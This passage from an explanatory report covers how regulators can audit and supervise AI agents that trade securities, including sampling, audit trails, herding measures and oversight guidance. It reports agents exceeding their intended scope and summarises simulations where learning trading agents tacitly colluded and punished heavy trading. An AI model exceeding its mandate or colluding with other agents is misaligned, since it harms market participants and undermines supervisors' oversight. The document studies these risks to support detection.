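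Under EU rules, a firm that uses somebody else's algorithm remains solely responsible for compliance. If one market participant's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible. A client with direct electronic access sends orders to the exchange under the broker's trading code, and the broker must ensure that the client complies. If the client isn't an investment firm, the broker bears this responsibility alone.

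Customers of an ordinary trading app usually don't have direct electronic access, and the briefing does not discuss chatbots connected to their accounts. Its reasoning still suggests that the broker, normally the only regulated firm involved, would be responsible.

### Guidance written for AI

FINRA first discussed AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, released on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA suggests that firms store prompts and outputs, track model versions, and have people regularly check outputs for errors and bias. For agents, firms may want to consider how to track actions and decisions, where to require human oversight, and how to restrict what the agent can do.

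These are suggestions, but a firm that ignored them would struggle to show that its supervision was reasonable. According to the report, a firm that relies on generative AI to supervise may also need procedures that address the model's integrity, reliability and accuracy. The planted cases and blind second reviews used to measure a human reviewer's error rate would provide evidence of these qualities.

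FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora, a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. This figure doesn't show how many let an agent trade, because the most common use in the 2026 report was summarizing documents and extracting information from them.

The new report warns that agents can exceed their intended scope and compound errors that began as hallucinations, and that "limited auditability" may worsen these risks. According to Almazora, the suggested safeguards are narrow system access, detailed activity logs, clear shutdown authority, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems.

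FINRA's suggestion to keep agents out of trading systems is hard to reconcile with products such as Robinhood's, which exist to let agents trade. FINRA may have had firms' internal agents in mind, and it did not ban the practice. But an examiner could reasonably ask any firm whose agent trades how it makes up for the missing safeguard. Random post-trade review and hard limits on losses would be part of a good answer.

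Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission told licensed firms in a November 2024 circular to treat investment recommendations from language models as high-risk. The circular said firms should validate and monitor the model, and have a person check its output for factual accuracy before it reaches the user. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 under which financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and assess the risk of each. An inventory would help outside auditors, who can't sample an agent's trades unless they know the agent exists.

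### How the FCA reviewed ten trading firms

*Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), describes a typical outside audit. The FCA chose ten large, medium and small principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. For each, it read the latest RTS 6 self-assessment, the validation report and supporting documents. It checked whether the firm had covered every part of RTS 6, how good the assessment was, and whether the evidence supported the conclusions. It then requested data and met the firms to examine weak areas more closely.

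All ten firms in the review had adequate pre-trade controls, and self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018. Some firms had outside auditors check their self-assessments and then tracked the auditors' recommendations. The best inventories described what each algorithm was supposed to do, who owned it, who could operate it and in which markets. Some firms also looked for changes that staff had wrongly classified as immaterial. Staff would be likely to make this mistake with a one-sentence edit to an AI agent's prompt.

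The weaknesses were mostly in governance. Some self-assessments left out whole parts of RTS 6, such as IT outsourcing and compliance training. At some firms, compliance staff knew too little about the algorithms to challenge the traders, or a few people had to handle a large volume of alerts. Firms that bought their algorithms relied on the vendor's simulation tests, and some poorly understood how the vendor had developed them. This last problem is likely to be common with AI agents, since few brokers build their own language models.

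The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and required two of the ten to provide attestations, which formally confirm that a firm has taken the agreed steps. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's answer to a freedom-of-information request, gives the number of attestations. The FCA released the original data request with that answer. By September 2025, it had sent firms no further data requests on the subject.

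The result of two firms in ten can't be used to estimate the rate across the industry. Even if the FCA had picked the firms at random, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 56%. More recent FCA work on wholesale banks also found weak testing of trading algorithms at individual firms, according to Grant Thornton's *Your guide to this week in regulation*.

This kind of audit is good at finding missing procedures and unclear responsibilities. It can't show how often an algorithm's trades go wrong, and the FCA's published account does not mention re-examining individual trades. A firm with excellent documents might have done well despite a 5% exception rate.

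### How a supervisor can sample trades

To measure the exception rate, a supervisor has to test a sample of trades. It should draw the sample from a list based on data the firm doesn't control, because a firm's own list can have gaps nobody has noticed, as JPMorgan's did.

Suppose a supervisor draws 100 of the hypothetical firm's AI-initiated trades at random from market-wide records and asks for the decision records by the next day. The short deadline makes it harder to reconstruct missing records. The firm produces 94, so the best estimate is that 6% of its trades have no usable record, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 12.6%. The firm had reported 60 missing records among 20,000 trades, or 0.3%. If that were right, the chance of finding six or more in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a million, so the firm's reconciliation must have missed something.

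The supervisor should also test the firm's reviewers by re-reviewing a sample of the trades they passed, without seeing the original verdicts. If 59 sampled trades contain no missed exceptions, the supervisor can be 95% confident that the reviewers missed exceptions in at most 5% of the trades they passed. At half an hour per trade, this takes about 30 hours, which is realistic for an examination team.

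It is hard for a regulator to tell which trades an AI system initiated. EU transaction reports help because they include a code for the person or algorithm inside the firm that made the investment decision. A separate field identifies who or what was responsible for the execution. Firms must send these reports to their national regulator by the end of the next working day. Each algorithm's code must be unique and stay the same over time, so a regulator can find every trade that an algorithm decided on and sample from them.

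The decision code covers only decisions made inside the firm. If a customer's own agent chose the trade, the report identifies the customer but doesn't show that AI was involved. The code also doesn't show which language model the algorithm uses, so the regulator would still need the firm's inventory.

The UK may shorten its version of these reports. Proposals that Laura Wiles summarises on the website Financial Institutions News would cut the number of fields in several kinds of report and move the rules into the FCA's handbook. The code that identifies the algorithm behind a trading decision is one of the fields most worth keeping for audits of AI-initiated trades.

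### The SEC's rethink of the Consolidated Audit Trail

In the US, the best list to sample from is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades that exchanges and brokers report. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) calls it the only source that gives regulators order-level information across markets. A supervisor could pick an order at random and follow it from the broker through each market to its execution.

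Before the CAT, regulators had to combine several incomplete sources. For decades, brokers answered questionnaires on blue paper, and in the late 1980s these became an electronic request system. Legal settlements in 1996 and 2000 led to separate audit trails for Nasdaq stocks and options. The SEC ordered a single trail in 2012 and approved the plan for it in 2016. The exchanges and FINRA reported that it was complete in July 2024.

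Less than two years later, in April 2026, the SEC opened a comprehensive review of the system, partly because of its cost. In 2016 the SEC had estimated that it would cost about $56 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The 2026 budget is lower, at about $156 million. The database received 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 611 billion per trading day, more than ten times the volume in the 2016 plan.

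Privacy is another reason. Since 2020, the SEC has gradually allowed the operators to leave out or delete Social Security numbers, birth dates, account numbers, names and addresses. Regulators still rely on other sources, including the electronic version of the blue questionnaires, to find out who placed an order.

A supervisor can start a random audit without names, because it can ask the broker for the decision record behind an order. Names matter more if someone runs agents at several brokers and the supervisor wants to see their combined trading.

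The SEC also asked for comments on the CAT's scope and processing times by 22 June. For random audits, slower processing would be a much better way to save money than leaving out orders, because an examiner checking last month's trades can wait another week for the data but can't sample unrecorded orders.

Neither the US Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) nor an EU transaction report can show whether a trade was within its mandate. Supervisors need market-wide data to choose which trades to review and to check that the firm's list of trades is complete. They also need decision records to judge the trades they choose.

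### Herding

Some risks are visible only in data from many firms. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board, FINRA and Canada's banking regulator have each flagged AI as a threat to financial stability. AI could threaten stability through herding, for example, in which many traders buy or sell the same thing at once.

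Suppose 50 brokers each have 2,000 customers whose agents read the same article and sell $500 of ROAR within ten minutes. Each broker sees $1 million of sales in a stock that normally trades $20 million in that time. Total sales are $50 million, two and a half times the normal volume, and the price falls sharply even though every sale might pass all seven tests.

A supervisor with data from all the brokers could use a measure that Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny proposed in 1992 for pension fund managers:

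herding = |share selling this stock − share selling across all stocks| − difference expected by chance

Suppose 1,000 agent accounts trade ROAR one day and 800 sell, while across all stocks 55% of agents' trades are sales. The gap is 25 percentage points. If the 1,000 accounts acted independently, chance alone would produce an average gap of about 1 point. Subtracting that gives a herding measure of about 24 points. If only ten accounts had traded and eight had sold, chance would account for about 13 points and the measure would be about 12. A single broker with only a few of these accounts would therefore have much weaker evidence than the supervisor.

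A high score doesn't prove that the agents caused the problem, since people might also have sold after reading the article. The supervisor can compare the agents' accounts with similar accounts run by people, or compare agents built on different models. If 96% of the 600 accounts using one vendor's model sold, but only 56% of the other 400 did, the model is the more likely explanation. This pattern is plausible because language models from the same developer tend to share mistakes. To compare models, the supervisor would have to ask brokers which model each account uses, and a broker may not know this for customers who connect their own.

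### Tacit collusion

Traders can also hurt a market by holding back. Tacit collusion means that competitors avoid competing hard without ever agreeing to do so.

Suppose two trading systems know that ROAR is worth $52.00 while it trades at $50.00. Every 1,000 shares they buy between them raise the price by $1.00, and both pay the final price:

| | Shares bought | Final price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
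| Both hold back | 500 and 500 | $51.00 | $500 and $500 |
| One breaks ranks | 750 and 500 | $51.25 | $562.50 and $375 |
| Both compete | 667 and 667 | $51.33 | $444 and $444 |

Both systems earn more if they both hold back, but each can do better in the short run by buying more. They will keep holding back only if something discourages them from buying more. The rest of the market loses because the price stays further from $52.00 and people who sell to the two systems get less.

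In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several informed traders repeatedly chose how much to buy or sell, alongside others who traded at random. The informed traders used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has been in each situation, usually picks the best one, and sometimes experiments. They could not communicate, and nobody had programmed them to cooperate. They still learned to trade less aggressively than they would have under competition, which raised their profits.

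In one of the two mechanisms the researchers identified, the programs learned to punish heavy trading. This happened when there was little random trading and prices reflected information poorly. If the price moved in a way that suggested someone had traded too heavily, all the programs traded aggressively for a while, then held back again.

With a lot of random trading, or with more efficient prices, the cause was a flaw in how the programs learned. When an aggressive order lost money through bad luck, the program stopped trying such orders and never learned that they were profitable on average. Lucky results did not have the same lasting effect, because the program kept using those actions until their scores became realistic. All the programs had this flaw, so they all ended up trading too cautiously.

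There are good reasons to doubt that real markets work like this. Q-learning programs need a very large number of rounds to learn in a market whose rules stay fixed, but real markets change and new competitors can enter. The simulated traders also used the same learning method, whereas real firms use many. An AI agent built on a language model doesn't learn from a table of past profits.

Some economists also object to calling the result collusion. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, found that simulated traders can reach high profits simply because they explored too little. The learning flaw that Dou, Goldstein and Ji describe is similar. Collusion and poor exploration both harm the market, but the remedies differ. Better exploration during training could correct the flaw, but it might not stop programs that have learned to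 punish each other.

A study that Ren and colleagues cite weakens the objection about language models. AI agents in the study charged more than the competitive price, though they are an indirect counterexample because they were setting prices rather than trading securities. These experiments show that tacit collusion between AI traders is possible, but not that it is happening on any exchange.

If programs punish each other, a supervisor might see several firms' algorithms trade much more heavily after an unusual price move and then all return to small orders. The learning flaw would leave no such pattern, so the supervisor could ask firms to run their agents in a simulation where larger orders are profitable and check whether the agents ever place them. The firms' own reviewers would probably find nothing, because an order for 500 ROAR shares breaks no limit, even if it would have been for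 667 under competition.
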